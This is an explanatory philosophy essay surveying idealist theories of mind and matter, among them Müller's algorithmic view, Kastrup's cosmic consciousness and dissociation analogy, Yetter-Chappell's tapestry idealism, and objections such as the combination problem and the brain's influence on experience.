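By Chalmers's definition this is not idealism, because the basic facts are not mental. "First-person" here means only that the theory gives the chances of what comes next for a state without referring to anything outside it. DeBrota and List (2026) use the phrase in a richer sense in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. Their first-person facts, such as the fact that I am seeing a beige computer screen, belong to conscious subjects, so a hard disk has none.

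Müller sets aside the question of why some states are conscious. If pain is a property of certain strings of bits, we still need to explain why those strings are painful, and physicalists face the same question about neurons. An idealist could assume that every self state is an experience, but this would imply that a person under anesthesia has experiences, and Müller's theorems do not depend on the assumption.

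### How the theory does on the four tests

The theory passes the first test because Müller can define strings and algorithmic probability without mentioning space, matter or physical laws. The computers in these definitions are mathematical objects, and he does not claim that any machine is running.

Müller's theory also passes half of the fourth test, simplicity, because it replaces the phenomenalist's long list of conditionals with two postulates and one definition. The other half, independent support, is harder to establish. Induction works very well in science, but a realist expects this too, because extending past patterns is a good way to predict a world with stable laws. So induction's success does not show that it makes things happen. Only Charlie or Bob could check the predictions that would set the theory apart, such as what happens to them.

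On the second test, Müller states a general bridge, which is that your external world is the computation that accounts for how your states change. He does not say what a tree or an electron is in this computation. He also calls these computations "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions", which sounds more like eliminating the physical world than reducing it.

The third test is whether the target's laws follow. Müller derives the possibility that some simple laws will appear to hold, along with agreement between observers, which physicists normally take for granted. He does not derive any particular law. Gravity, for example, is one of many regularities that a computable world might have, and the theorems would still be true if objects fell upward. Sienicki notes that Müller's preliminary results about quantum phenomena rest on substantial assumptions and fall well short of deriving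 quantum theory. Müller lists recovering features of quantum theory as one of his two main open problems.

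## Could matter be the experience of tiny minds or of one universal mind?

Müller leaves open what an electron is. Realist idealists say it is mental. Micro-idealists take it to be the experience of the electron's own tiny mind, and cosmic idealists take it to be part of the experience of one universal mind.

### How an experience could be a mass

Both groups start from Russell's point that physicists describe what matter does, not what it is in itself. In Newton's physics, a body with more mass is harder to accelerate, because a force F accelerates a body of mass m at a rate of F/m. Bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ also attract each other with a force of Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Einstein explained the attraction differently, but he too described mass by what it does.

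An idealist can treat mass as Kim treated genes, and propose that some quality of experience does both jobs and therefore is mass.

Chalmers adds that the quality must come in amounts, because mass does. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, has about 207 times its mass. If the quality is a kind of intensity and mass is proportional to it, the muon's experience must be about 207 times as intense as the electron's. One pain can be worse than another, but it is doubtful that any pain is exactly 207 times as bad as another. The idealist can say that the experiences of particles have this numerical structure even if ours do not, though that makes it harder to imagine what those experiences are like.

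If we replace mass in Newton's equations with the intensity of a particle's experience, every prediction stays the same. Charge can be replaced in a similar way. The laws of motion then follow, but only because the idealist has copied them from physics. Physicists, by contrast, derived the gas law from a mechanics they already had reason to accept. Nobody knows any laws about the intensity of an electron's experience except those we get by rewriting physics, and the rewriting would work equally well for a quality that was not mental. The rewriting therefore shows that idealism is compatible with physics, but it doesn't reduce physics to consciousness.

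### Which relation between minds could be distance?

Both roles of mass involve distance, so an idealist who wants to explain mass must also explain distance. This is hard for micro-idealists. An electron's mass could be a state of its own mind, but being a nanometer apart is a relation between two electrons, so micro-idealists need a relation between two minds that has a magnitude and changes as the electrons move.

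Chalmers looks for a relation between minds among those we know from our own experience. If you hear a doorbell while reading, the sound and the look of the page belong together in one consciousness, but this relation holds within a single mind. Empathy and joint attention connect people, but Ann's sadness for Ben seems to consist only of her state, his state and the way his affected hers.

Micro-idealists have several other options:

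- Position could be a quality that each particle has on its own, like a set of felt coordinates. But physicists treat coordinates as labels. Shifting the whole grid a mile to the left changes no prediction, whereas on this view one grid would be the true one and nobody could ever detect which.
- Space could be a thing in its own right, to which every particle is related. Space would then have to be mental too, which brings in a cosmic mind, and it is no clearer how a particle's mind could be related to that.
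- Space might not be basic. String theory, loop quantum gravity and causal set theory all have versions in which spacetime comes from something deeper. But in most of them the deeper structure has spaces or a geometry of its own, so the problem returns.
- Space could be non-mental. In that case the view is no longer strictly idealism, though Chalmers thinks it is close enough to be interesting.

Cosmic idealists can explain spatial relations more easily. When you look at the night sky, the distance between two stars in your visual field is a relation between parts of a single experience. Physical space could similarly be the layout of a universal mind's experience. But relativity complicates this, because observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The universal mind's experience therefore can't simply be a series of snapshots, unless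 one observer is right about which events are simultaneous.

### How could a feeling make particles repel each other?

Suppose some feeling plays the role of charge. Many philosophers think that what a thing is like doesn't settle what it does. If so, particles with the same feeling could have attracted each other, and their repelling each other is an additional fact that does not seem mental.

An idealist could follow David Hume and say that there are only regularities in what happens, and nothing that makes it happen. Another option is to accept basic dispositions as long as they are dispositions to have experiences, much as Pelczar accepts basic potentials. The most ambitious option is to argue that some experiences have their effects because of how they feel. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Powers*, argues for this with the example of pain:

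1. If a cause necessitates its effect, we should be unable to conceive of the cause without the effect. We should also be able to predict the effect from the cause alone, and to explain it without appealing to a law.
2. Physical causes fail these requirements. We can conceive of a dropped stone staying in the air, and we know that it falls only because we have seen stones fall.
3. Pain meets them. It is hard to conceive of that feeling making someone try to get more of it, and a person who felt it for the first time would know what it made them want to do.
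4. So pain necessitates trying to avoid it.

Mørch claims only that pain makes people try to avoid it when no other motive interferes, so people who clean their wounds although it hurts are not a counterexample. Nor does she claim that the attempt always succeeds. By "pain" she means the feeling. If she defined pain as whatever makes people avoid things, her conclusion would be trivial, just as it is trivial that charged particles repel if "charge" means a disposition to repel.

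Epiphenomenalists believe that pain has no effects, so Mørch also defends the weaker claim that if pain makes its subject do anything, it makes them try to avoid it. This is plausible, but an idealist also has to explain the exact strength of physical forces in terms of experience. Two electrons a nanometer apart repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, and with a quarter of that force at two nanometers. Nobody has described a feeling from which we could work out these numbers.

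Pain also acts on the one who feels it, whereas an electron's charge acts on other particles. Cosmic idealists avoid this difficulty because they hold that every cause is in the same mind as its effect, as when one thought leads to another, but they still have to explain the numerical quantities in physics.

### Quantum states that belong to wholes

Two entangled electrons can be in a joint state in which measuring both spins along the same direction gives opposite results, for any direction. They can also be in a joint state in which vertical measurements give opposite results and horizontal ones give the same result. Each electron on its own is exactly alike in the two cases, since any spin measurement on it gives each result half the time. The cases differ only in the state of the pair. If every experience belongs to a single electron and plays the role of that electron's own state, both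 cases involve the same experiences, and the micro-idealist cannot tell them apart.

Kastrup uses entanglement to argue for a universal mind in *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018). In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that when two inanimate systems interact, they become entangled, and that any third system that interacts with them joins the entangled whole. Kastrup concludes that the inanimate universe is a single indivisible whole. He also thinks micro-idealists and others who believe in tiny minds confuse an experience with the one who has it. He argues that our ability to divide what we perceive into ever smaller bits shows only how perception presents things, just as a person on a television screen appears as pixels but isn't made of them.

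Entanglement is no problem for a cosmic idealist, who can say that the quantum state and the experience both belong to the universe. But Chalmers notes that cosmic idealism fails if every universe is part of a bigger one, just as micro-idealism fails if there are no smallest things.

An idealist might also hold that matter is the experience of wholes smaller than the universe. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory links consciousness to how far the causal powers of a whole system exceed those of its separate parts. Tononi says that only consciousness exists intrinsically, which sounds like idealism. But a system with just one component has no integrated information, so on this reading it doesn't truly exist, although we may need such systems to explain what happens. Chalmers says that if Tononi grants that they exist, the view looks much less like idealism. Mørch,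 in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, argues that the theory as it stands also conflicts with the idea that experiences play the roles physicists describe. She suggests two ways to remove the conflict, one of which changes a postulate of the theory.

### What would a universal mind think about?

A universal mind's experience might resemble seeing, thinking or imagining, or be unlike anything we know. Either way, it must have the structure of the physical universe and change as the laws of physics require. A mind that did only this would not reason, value anything, make decisions or do much else that we associate with minds. Chalmers calls this the austerity problem and asks why a cosmic mind, if there is one, should be so bare.

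Such a mind could exist, since a person dozing in the sun has experiences without doing much reasoning. But the less the universal mind resembles any mind we know, the less we learn by calling it a mind. If all we can say about its experience is that it has the structure of physics, we have only added the word "experience" to the physicist's description.

The idealist could give the universal mind further thoughts and feelings. But physics provides no evidence for these extra states, and they seem to have no effect on anything we observe. Chalmers calls this the problem of excess baggage. He describes one way the extra states could have a purpose. A vastly intelligent being might imagine a universe in complete detail, perhaps to find out how it would develop. The being's curiosity would then explain why our universe exists, although our universe might be a minor part of its mental life.

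Chalmers adapts an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to suggest that this is likely. If simulated people will vastly outnumber others, we are probably simulated. Superintelligent beings will run most of the simulations, and they could run them in their own minds without a separate computer. So we probably exist in the mind of such a being. Chalmers admits that the being's simulation might not be conscious, and that the being could itself live in a non-mental world. The argument also depends on guesses about what superintelligent beings would do.

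### Moore's argument

The English philosopher G. E. Moore published "The Refutation of Idealism" in 1903. The argument, as Chalmers presents it, is roughly as follows:

1. To have a sensation of blue is to be aware of blue.
2. The blue that one is aware of is not itself an experience, and it does not consist in experiences.
3. So something exists that is not mental.

Many philosophers now think that blue, in this sense, is an abstract property. Idealism is a claim about concrete things, so an idealist can accept that experience relates us to such properties. But if the universal mind has an experience as of a blue object outside it, it is hallucinating, because nothing exists outside it. Chalmers finds this "at least odd". He suggests that the mind may only be imagining the object, which involves no mistake, or that its experience may represent only its own structure or other experiences.

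Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school, and Yogacara, a Buddhist one, offer a more radical reply. Their "non-dual" account denies that experience is, at the deepest level, divided into a subject and an object the subject is aware of. At that level, experience might be pure awareness, or a pure quality with nobody aware of it. R. E. Allinson pointed out in 1978 that this blocks the first step of Moore's argument.

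It is hard to understand what such an experience would be. This is a problem for idealists, because they often argue that we know what experience is like and have no idea what a non-mental inner nature would be. Some Buddhists hold that certain kinds of meditation give access to the fundamental form of consciousness, but this doesn't much help people who haven't had the experience.

### Kastrup's unseen tree

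In Kastrup's analytic idealism, the only basic thing is cosmic consciousness. Experiences are patterns of "self-excitation" in it, no more separate from it than a dance is from the dancer. Kastrup calls all experiences other than perceptions "thoughts", and he says that the inanimate world is what the thoughts of cosmic consciousness look like from outside. *Introducing The Idea of the World* (Kastrup 2018) describes the universe as the appearance of a "possibly instinctual" thought. This makes the austerity problem less pressing, because we don't expect instinct to involve reasoning.

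Kastrup thinks each living thing is a part of cosmic consciousness that has become closed off from the rest, and that only living things perceive the rest from outside. In his view, there were thoughts before life began, but no perceptions. Now the thoughts surrounding each living thing affect it at its boundary, and it experiences this effect as perception. He adopts Hoffman's comparison of perception to a computer desktop, and holds that the colors and textures we perceive are a useful code for thoughts that feel quite different.

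Something out there would therefore still exist if nobody were looking, as he says in the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019). An unseen mountain consists of thoughts in cosmic consciousness that would look like a mountain to us. Mountains, spoons and thermostats have no experiences of their own.

An unseen tree is a different case because it is alive. Kastrup thinks everything with a metabolism has an inner life, including plants and amoebae. So on his view, the tree in the courtyard is another closed-off part of cosmic consciousness, and its trunk and leaves are how its experiences look to others. Those experiences continue when nobody is looking, but there is nothing green.

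Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, build on Kastrup's theory to argue that a machine that begs not to be switched off is not conscious, because only living things are. Kastrup defends this line between the living and the inanimate partly by pointing to behavior. Some amoebae, for example, build symmetrical shells out of sand grains. He sets aside the behavior of robots because people designed them to imitate living things.

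His argument from entanglement also depends on the line, since he exempts conscious organisms because, he says, they can perform quantum measurements. Many physicists see no reason for this exemption, because organisms are made of the same particles as everything else. Without the exemption, the argument still supports a single whole, but it gives no reason to think that minds end where bodies do.

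Kastrup says we can transfer the mathematics of physics to cosmic consciousness in a "straightforward and seamless" way, with no loss of predictions. This is the same substitution as replacing mass with intensity. He models cosmic consciousness on the human mind, in which a feeling calls up an idea, which triggers a memory. He does not explain why thoughts linked in this way would obey the equations of quantum field theory.

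### Yetter-Chappell's unseen tree

Other idealists want the tree to keep its color when nobody is looking. *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective* defends the view that every object has, or corresponds to, a conscious perspective of its own. Objects can then persist without God's help, and the colors we perceive really belong to them.

In *Idealism Without God*, Yetter-Chappell begins with the popular reading of Berkeley on which the tree in the quad continues to exist because God perceives it. She argues that this requires only God's sensory experiences and their unity in one consciousness, so she drops God's love, knowledge and intentions. Chalmers considers the bareness of what remains a problem, but it is deliberate, since she sees no reason why whatever sustains the tree should have beliefs or desires.

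This leaves the vast unity of experiences that Yetter-Chappell describes in *The View from Everywhere* and compares to a tapestry. In *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, she uses a daffodil to explain how it is woven. The flower looks yellow to her. It would look purple to someone whose colors were inverted, and a bee sees ultraviolet stripes on it. She sees no reason to favor any of these experiences, so she counts all of them as part of the flower. But a flower can't be both yellow all over and purple all over, so she says it is yellow from one perspective and purple from another. On her view, these experiences, each tied to its perspective, join to form a thread. The relations that weave the threads into a world are ones we know from our own experience, such as the way a color seems to belong to a shape.

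An unseen tree is therefore green and rough and smells of pine. These are actual experiences, whereas for Mill they would be only possible ones. When you look at the tree, some of them also become part of your mind while remaining part of the tapestry. If you hallucinate a tree, you have a new experience that belongs only to you. This account assumes that two experiences can each share a consciousness with a third without sharing one with each other. The tree's greenness shares a consciousness with your headache and with the rest of the tapestry, but your headache is not part of the tapestry. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

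### Color, molecules and too many laws

On this view, atoms and molecules are also made of experiences, including ones like the images that physicists produce with electron beams. But Yetter-Chappell doesn't think that a daffodil's yellow consists of molecules. She proposes extra laws by which the right arrangement of molecules gives rise to yellow, much as dualists think that brains give rise to experiences. A flower with the same molecules could therefore have lacked the color, so the explanatory gap that physicalists face between brains and experiences reappears between a flower's molecules and its yellow. She thinks we should expect this gap, because scientists don't find properties like greenness when they study molecules.

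The laws raise another problem. Physicists can explain melting ice by how its molecules move. But in the tapestry, each molecule includes every way it could appear to any possible perceiver. All these appearances have to change together, so when lightning strikes a tree, what you would see, what a bat would hear and what a Martian would perceive must all change. Yetter-Chappell thinks that needing a separate law for each thread would be a serious drawback, and that it would be worse if nothing explained why the laws agree.

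She tentatively suggests that the laws of physics might need to govern only one thread of experience, because the others would change with it, as they do when you lift one thread of a tapestry. For example, if a line appears across the blue in your experience of a blue circle, it also divides the circle, without any further change to the shape. If this fails, she suggests, higher laws could keep the ordinary ones in step.

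The blue circle is a special case because its color fills its shape, so any line through one is also a line through the other. The look of a burning tree and its echo don't share a region in this way, so something else has to determine which change in the look goes with which change in the echo. For a physicalist, the tree does this because it reflects both the light and the sound. But Yetter-Chappell takes the tree to be the collection of looks and echoes, which is what needs explaining.

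## How could human minds be made out of other minds?

William James imagined twelve men who each hear one word of a twelve-word sentence. However the men are arranged, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody in the group is thinking of the whole sentence. James was attacking the theory that a person's mind is a compound of tiny minds, and Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, treats the passage as the most influential statement of the difficulty with that theory.

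James thought the same about feelings. A hundred feelings packed together remain a hundred separate feelings. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group did appear, it would be a 101st feeling and "a totally new fact", which nobody could have deduced from the others. By contrast, the energy of an ideal gas is just the sum of its molecules' energies, so we can deduce it from them.

Micro-idealists have to explain how small minds add up to a human mind, as small amounts of energy add up to a larger one. A human brain contains roughly 3 × 10²⁷ quarks and electrons, and if each has an experience, your experience has to be made up of theirs. Cosmic idealists start with one mind and have to explain how it contains billions of human minds. Chalmers calls both difficulties the constitution problem.

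### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the problem into questions about subjects, qualities and structure. A subject is someone who has experiences. James's example of the twelve men raises the question of how some subjects could together amount to another subject.

One question is where all the qualities of human experience come from. Physics has only a few basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If each of these is a quality of experience, those few qualities have to make up every color, smell and pain. Mixing colors doesn't explain how they could. In an example that Kastrup borrows from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, a field of tightly packed red and yellow dots looks orange from far enough away, but the orange is in the viewer's experience and the dots stay red and yellow.

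The question about structure is why experience is not laid out like a brain. If the experiences of particles play the roles that physicists describe, they are presumably arranged as the particles are, and the experience they make up in a brain should have the tangled structure of its neurons. Yet a red wall looks smooth, and its parts are arranged in your visual field roughly as they are in the room. Cosmic idealists have to explain how your experience of the smooth red wall could be part of an experience that has the structure of the whole physical universe. Chalmers considers this mismatch one of the stronger arguments against views on which the experiences of particles make up ours. He also warns that an answer to one question may conflict with the answers to the others.

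### Goff's argument

The question about subjects has produced the sharpest argument. Chalmers's versions largely follow one that Philip Goff published in 2009. Against cosmic idealism, it runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of the universal mind, with all its experiences, existing without any other subject.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the universal mind and its experiences do not guarantee that you exist.
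4. If they do not guarantee that you exist, you do not exist in virtue of them.
5. So you do not exist in virtue of the universal mind.

The same argument can be made against micro-idealism, with all the tiny minds in place of the universal one. Both arguments have the form of the zombie argument against physicalism, but they start from facts about the basic minds instead of physical facts. Chalmers describes "panpsychist zombies", which match us in every particle and in every particle's experience, but have no experience of their own.

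A physicalist can reject the second step in all of these arguments. Idealists who gave up physicalism because they could conceive of zombies can't easily do the same, so they do better to attack the first step. Perhaps we seem able to conceive of the basic minds without ours only because we don't know what it is like to be a quark or a universe. Chalmers imagines that Mary, the color scientist in the black-and-white room, learns what it is like to be every kind of particle. He thinks it is unclear whether she could then work out what it is like to see red.

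In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici also suggests that we are ignorant of some key facts about how experiences combine. Everyone, not only panpsychists, has to explain things like how a sound and a sight come together in one consciousness or how experience gets its structure. This is a fair defense of panpsychism on qualities and structure, but it helps less with subjects, because a sound and a sight that come together already belong to one person.

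Pleading ignorance also weakens the idealists' case, because one of their arguments was that we know what experience is but have no idea what a non-mental inner nature would be. Chalmers points out that we arguably understand experience well enough to see that some subjects cannot make up another. Someone who thinks that matter has an unknown, non-mental nature can more easily say that the answer lies in what we don't know.

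The philosopher Sam Coleman gives a reason to think that the obstacle is more than a lack of imagination. Suppose one tiny mind sees only blue and another sees only red. A larger mind made from them might see purple, or might see both colors. Either way, it doesn't see only blue, so at least one of the original points of view is gone. Some philosophers accept this and say that the small minds fuse into the large one and cease to exist. But then the large mind replaces the small ones rather than consisting of them.

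### Could I be the universal mind?

Goff's argument assumes that you and the universal mind are distinct subjects. A cosmic idealist can deny this and say that you are the universal mind. On this view, everyone else is the universal mind too, so we are all the same subject. If Ann has a toothache, Ben has it too, even though he would say he doesn't.

Chalmers thinks an idealist could explain Ben's denial by saying that the universal mind has split into fragments that lack access to one another. Ben has the toothache but can't notice it while he is being Ben. The philosopher Ned Block has argued that people are conscious of more than they can report, and Ben's case would be the same phenomenon on a much larger scale. Chalmers considers the view coherent and the most promising answer for cosmic idealists.

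This view implies that each of us is having nearly every experience in the universe but is unaware of almost all of them. Idealists often start from the claim that we know our own experiences better than anything else. That claim is harder to defend if a person can be wrong about whether they have a toothache.

A micro-idealist could similarly say that you are one of the particles in your brain. Your mind would then depend on what happened to that particle. If it were an electron, every electron in the universe should be having your experiences, since all electrons are physically alike. A large entangled system in the brain would be a better candidate, but Chalmers notes that the brain does not seem to contain the stable entanglement this requires.

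### Could I be part of a larger mind?

Goff has defended the view that the universal mind contains ours. Freya Mathews and Itay Shani compare each of us to a vortex in an ocean of consciousness. These views let Ann and Ben be different people, but the parts of a mind are not usually minds. Your visual experience is part of your whole experience, but there does not seem to be a second person in your head who only sees. Chalmers adds that even if there were, that person's existence would not follow from yours.

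Goff supposes that the universe has further properties, neither mental nor known to us, that explain how one subject can contain another. Chalmers points out that this gives up idealism. Shani says that experience becomes concentrated within a boundary, which separates the vortex from the ocean. Kastrup objects that concentrating experience doesn't separate it from the rest, since he remains aware of what is at the edge of his vision while he concentrates on the words he is typing.

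### Could a law of nature produce new minds?

James allowed that a 101st feeling might appear by "a curious physical law". On this view, a new subject comes into existence when particles form a working brain, or when the universal mind reaches a certain state. Chalmers places Yetter-Chappell's theory in this group.

An idealist can accept such laws more easily than a physicalist can, since adding new minds still leaves everything basic mental. It is harder to explain how the new minds could have effects. If experiences play the roles of mass and charge, the experiences in your arm and brain are already enough to make your hand pull back from a flame. Your pain is a further experience, and by Kim's exclusion argument it causes nothing unless it moves particles in ways that physics does not predict. Dualists face the same difficulty. The idealist can say that one mind acting on another is easier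 to understand than a mind acting on matter, but physics would be incomplete either way. As Chalmers says, this gives up a main attraction of the approach, that consciousness could have physical effects without any change to physics.

### Could there be experiences that nobody has?

Some Buddhist philosophers deny that there are subjects. If experiences belong to nobody, idealists do not have to explain how some subjects make up another. But experiences still come in groups. Your sight of this page goes together with the sounds you are hearing, not with those heard by someone in another city. So idealists must still explain how a universal group of experiences could make up your group, and Goff's argument applies to groups as well as to subjects. Chalmers thinks the problem may be easier in this form, though he is not sure he can make sense of an experience that nobody has.

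Coleman takes a related position in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*. He thinks the world consists of qualities like the ones we experience, such as redness, but that these qualities can exist without anyone experiencing them. This avoids the problem of combining subjects, because there are no subjects at the fundamental level. It is not idealism in Chalmers's sense, because a red that nobody experiences is not a mental fact. Coleman also has to explain how an unexperienced quality becomes an experienced one.

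### Does the mathematics of agents combine subjects?

Hoffman and colleagues say that conscious agents combine and fuse, but their mathematics combines only the Markov kernels, the tables that describe the agents.

If two agents do not affect each other and each goes on seeing red with probability 0.8, the probability that both go on seeing red is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Multiplying the other probabilities in the same way gives a table for the pair. The same method works for James's twelve men. If each man has two words he might be thinking of, the group has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, and a table with 4,096 rows gives the probability of every change. Every entry can be correct without anyone thinking of the sentence. Multiplying a table by itself does not create a new mind either, since the result only describes the same agent at longer intervals.

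The mathematics combines descriptions of agents, and the theorists add the assumption that the agents themselves fuse when the rows of their table become equal. Coleman's question applies to this assumption. If the agent that sees only red and the agent that sees only green survive the fusion, James would say that we still have two feelings. If they do not survive, the new agent replaces them and is not made of them. The theorists could present their assumption as a law of nature that produces new minds. It would at least be more exact than most such laws, because it would specify when a new mind appears.

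### People as personalities of one mind

Kastrup thinks psychiatry shows how one mind can become many. He represents a healthy mind as a network of experiences linked by arrows of association, in which a path of arrows leads from any experience to any other. Dissociation removes some of the arrows, which can leave a group of experiences that evoke one another but can't evoke, or be evoked by, anything outside the group.

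Kastrup takes such a group to be an "alter", the clinical term for one of the personalities of a patient with dissociative identity disorder. In his view, living things are closed-off parts of cosmic consciousness, and these parts are its alters. You cannot read other people's thoughts because no arrows lead from your experiences to theirs.

The network specifies which experiences lead to which, but Goff's argument is about who has them. Kastrup says that alters are different subjects, but also that the basic sense of "I" in every alter is that of cosmic consciousness and that the separation between alters is an illusion. If alters are different subjects, Goff can reply that the broken network is conceivable without those subjects. If they are all one subject, as Chalmers reads the proposal, then the subject who is Ben also has Ann's toothache.

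*Alters of the Cosmos* (2018), a critical post on the blog Conscious Entities, asks why the alters are not sealed off completely once the arrows are gone. Kastrup's answer is that experiences outside an alter can still influence those inside without evoking them, as in perception. The post also asks why alters should look like evolved animals, how sex between two of them produces a third, and what happens when someone starves. Kastrup claims that a living body is how an alter looks from outside. This pairs each body with an alter but does not explain why alters should reproduce or need food.

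### The patient with blind personalities

Kastrup's most striking evidence is the case of a German patient known as B. T. She lost her sight after an accident at age 20, and doctors blamed brain damage. Years later, during psychotherapy for dissociative identity disorder, she showed ten personalities. Strasburger and Waldvogel (2015) report in *Sight and blindness in the same person* that after 15 years of misdiagnosis, some of the personalities regained their sight while others stayed blind.

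They checked this by recording the electrical response of her visual cortex to large, bright stimuli. A normal response appeared about a tenth of a second after the stimulus when a sighted personality was in control, but there was no response when a blind one was. She could switch between these states within seconds. An earlier report, *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* (Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues, 2010), describes brain scans with the same pattern. The primary visual cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, were active in the sighted state and inactive in the blind one.

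Neuroskeptic notes in *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain* (2015) that an experienced tester watched to make sure the woman was looking at the stimuli. She might have been letting her eyes go out of focus, though the blur would have had to be extreme. Her case is also unusual. According to The NESS's *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* (2026), a 2001 study of 72 people with psychologically caused blindness found normal responses in all of them.

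If the finding is right, a change of personality can shut down vision at an early stage. But you and I are conscious at the same time, so Kastrup needs one mind in which some experiences go on while hidden from others. In B. T.'s blind state, her visual cortex was not responding, so there is no sign that anyone was seeing. She seems to have stopped having visual experiences, rather than having them hidden from the rest of her mind.

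Kastrup cites Morton Prince's early twentieth-century study of a patient called Miss Beauchamp as evidence that personalities can be conscious simultaneously. One of her personalities seemed to stay awake and active while another was in charge. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes alters that fight for control of the body and interfere with one another's lives. This is the right kind of evidence, but it consists of what patients say and do, and a single subject who switched quickly and believed she had been present all along might say and do much the same.

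### How separate are the personalities?

Kastrup also relies on *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues, 2014). The researchers enrolled 15 women with the disorder and 15 actresses asked to imitate it, and could use the scans of 11 patients and 12 actresses. Each woman rested in a scanner twice, first as a personality that copes with daily life and then as one preoccupied with past trauma. Blood flow in the patients' brains differed between the two personalities, and the differences were not the same as the actresses'.

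This is some evidence that the patients were not just acting. It is weak evidence about particular brain areas, because the researchers did not correct their statistical thresholds for the large number of points in the brain they compared. They also scanned the personalities one after the other, so the study does not show whether two can be conscious at once.

Kastrup's network predicts that one alter's memories will mean nothing to another. *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) tested this with personal details such as a favorite food or the name of a best friend. Each patient supplied the details as one personality and took the test as another that said it did not know them. She had to press "yes" for a few words she had just learned and "no" for everything else, as fast as possible. People are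 slower to press "no" for words that mean something to them. Eleven patients took part, and the analysis covers nine.

| Group | Irrelevant words | The other personality's details | The tested personality's own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 462 ms | 487 ms | 491 ms |
| Women imitating the disorder (23) | 471 ms | 497 ms | 525 ms |
| Other women (27) | 449 ms | 452 ms | 480 ms |

The other women had no second personality, so the words in their middle column were also irrelevant. The patients slowed down by 26 milliseconds for details they said they didn't know. The imitators, who knew the details and were trying to hide it, slowed down by the same amount. Huntjens and colleagues conclude that information passes between the personalities even though patients experience amnesia.

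Nine patients is a small sample, but Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*, reviewed 272 studies and found that most experiments do not confirm amnesia between personalities. They also consider the diagnosis insufficiently validated. Kastrup could reply that the other personality's memories influence the patient without being evoked, as he says of perception. This would save his model, but it would then be unclear what result in such an experiment could count against it.

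### From a patient to the universe

*Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*, a Scientific American article that Kastrup co-wrote, explicitly extends the idea from patients to the cosmos. It argues that "if something analogous to DID happens at a universal level", one consciousness could give rise to many. The clinical evidence bears on whether a human mind can divide, but not on whether anything similar happens at a universal level.

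Dissociation in patients may be a poor model for how a universal mind could divide into human minds. All the patients have brains, and Strasburger and Waldvogel suggest that B. T.'s brain blocked signals from her eyes, possibly at the thalamus. The NESS treats the case as a brain affecting itself, while Kastrup reads the brain activity as the outward appearance of dissociation. Both readings fit the recordings equally well. But nobody has found anything in the wider universe that divides experiences as the process in B. T.'s brain seems to have done, and Chalmers thinks it is not at all clear how to find it.

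The scale is different too. The patients Huntjens and colleagues recruited each reported between 4 and 39 personalities, which shared one body and usually took turns. Kastrup counts every organism as an alter, and the earth has about 10³⁰ bacteria, all alive at once.

Even if psychiatrists proved that one subject had become several, they would have shown only that this happens, as neuroscientists have shown that pain accompanies certain brain activity. The new subjects might consist in the old one and its experiences, or they might have arisen from it by a law like the one James described. Clinical observations would be the same in both cases. If they arose by such a law, each alter is a new basic mind, and cosmic consciousness is not the only basic thing.

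## Does the dependence of experience on the brain count against idealism?

Kastrup treats brain activity as the outward appearance of a person's experiences. Most neuroscientists would say that experience depends on the brain, because interfering with a person's brain can change what that person experiences.

Anesthetics leave most patients with nothing to report, but other interventions are much more selective. In *Cerebral visual motion blindness* (1992), magnetic pulses to V5, a patch of cortex about a centimeter across, temporarily took away people's ability to see motion. Hoffman and colleagues say that if a magnetic device inhibits area V4 on the left side of the brain, the right half of the visual field looks like a black-and-white photograph until the device is removed. They cite no experiment for this, but *The anatomy of cerebral achromatopsia* reports that injuries near V4 on one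 side remove color from the opposite half of the visual field. Stimulation can also add experiences. When researchers passed a current through color-selective sites in one surgical patient's brain, he saw rainbows on top of whatever he was looking at.

The objection to idealism is then:

1. Changing a person's brain changes their experience in specific, predictable ways.
2. So experience depends on the brain.
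3. If idealism is true, the brain depends on experience.
4. Two things cannot each depend on the other.
5. So idealism is false.

The argument that idealism is false because experience depends on the brain is invalid, since it uses both "experience" and "depends" in two senses. The experiments show that one person's experience depends on that person's brain. Idealists say that the brain consists in experiences, but these need not be that person's. The experiments also concern causes, whereas idealism is about what things consist in. A thing can affect what it consists in, as when an army's movements affect where each of its soldiers goes.

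The objection works against anyone who thinks human minds operate independently of bodies. Other idealists still have to explain what happens when a magnetic pulse removes color from a person's experience.

### Appearances and icons

In *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, Kastrup (2017) says that a drug or a magnetic pulse is how certain experiences outside a person's mind look to us. These experiences disrupt the person's own, much as a worrying thought can spoil a good mood. Kastrup can also say that a brain surgeon acts on the mental process itself, and that the cut tissue is how the result looks. This would be his reply to the objection that changing an appearance should not change the thing itself, since drawing on a photograph does nothing to the person in it.

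He also argues that anesthesia may not remove experience. Patients who wake up remembering nothing may have forgotten what they experienced, as people sometimes recall a dream only hours after waking. Pilots who black out from extreme acceleration have reported memorable dreams. This is a fair point about anesthesia, but it does not apply to losing the experience of color or motion, because people who are awake can describe that loss while it is happening.

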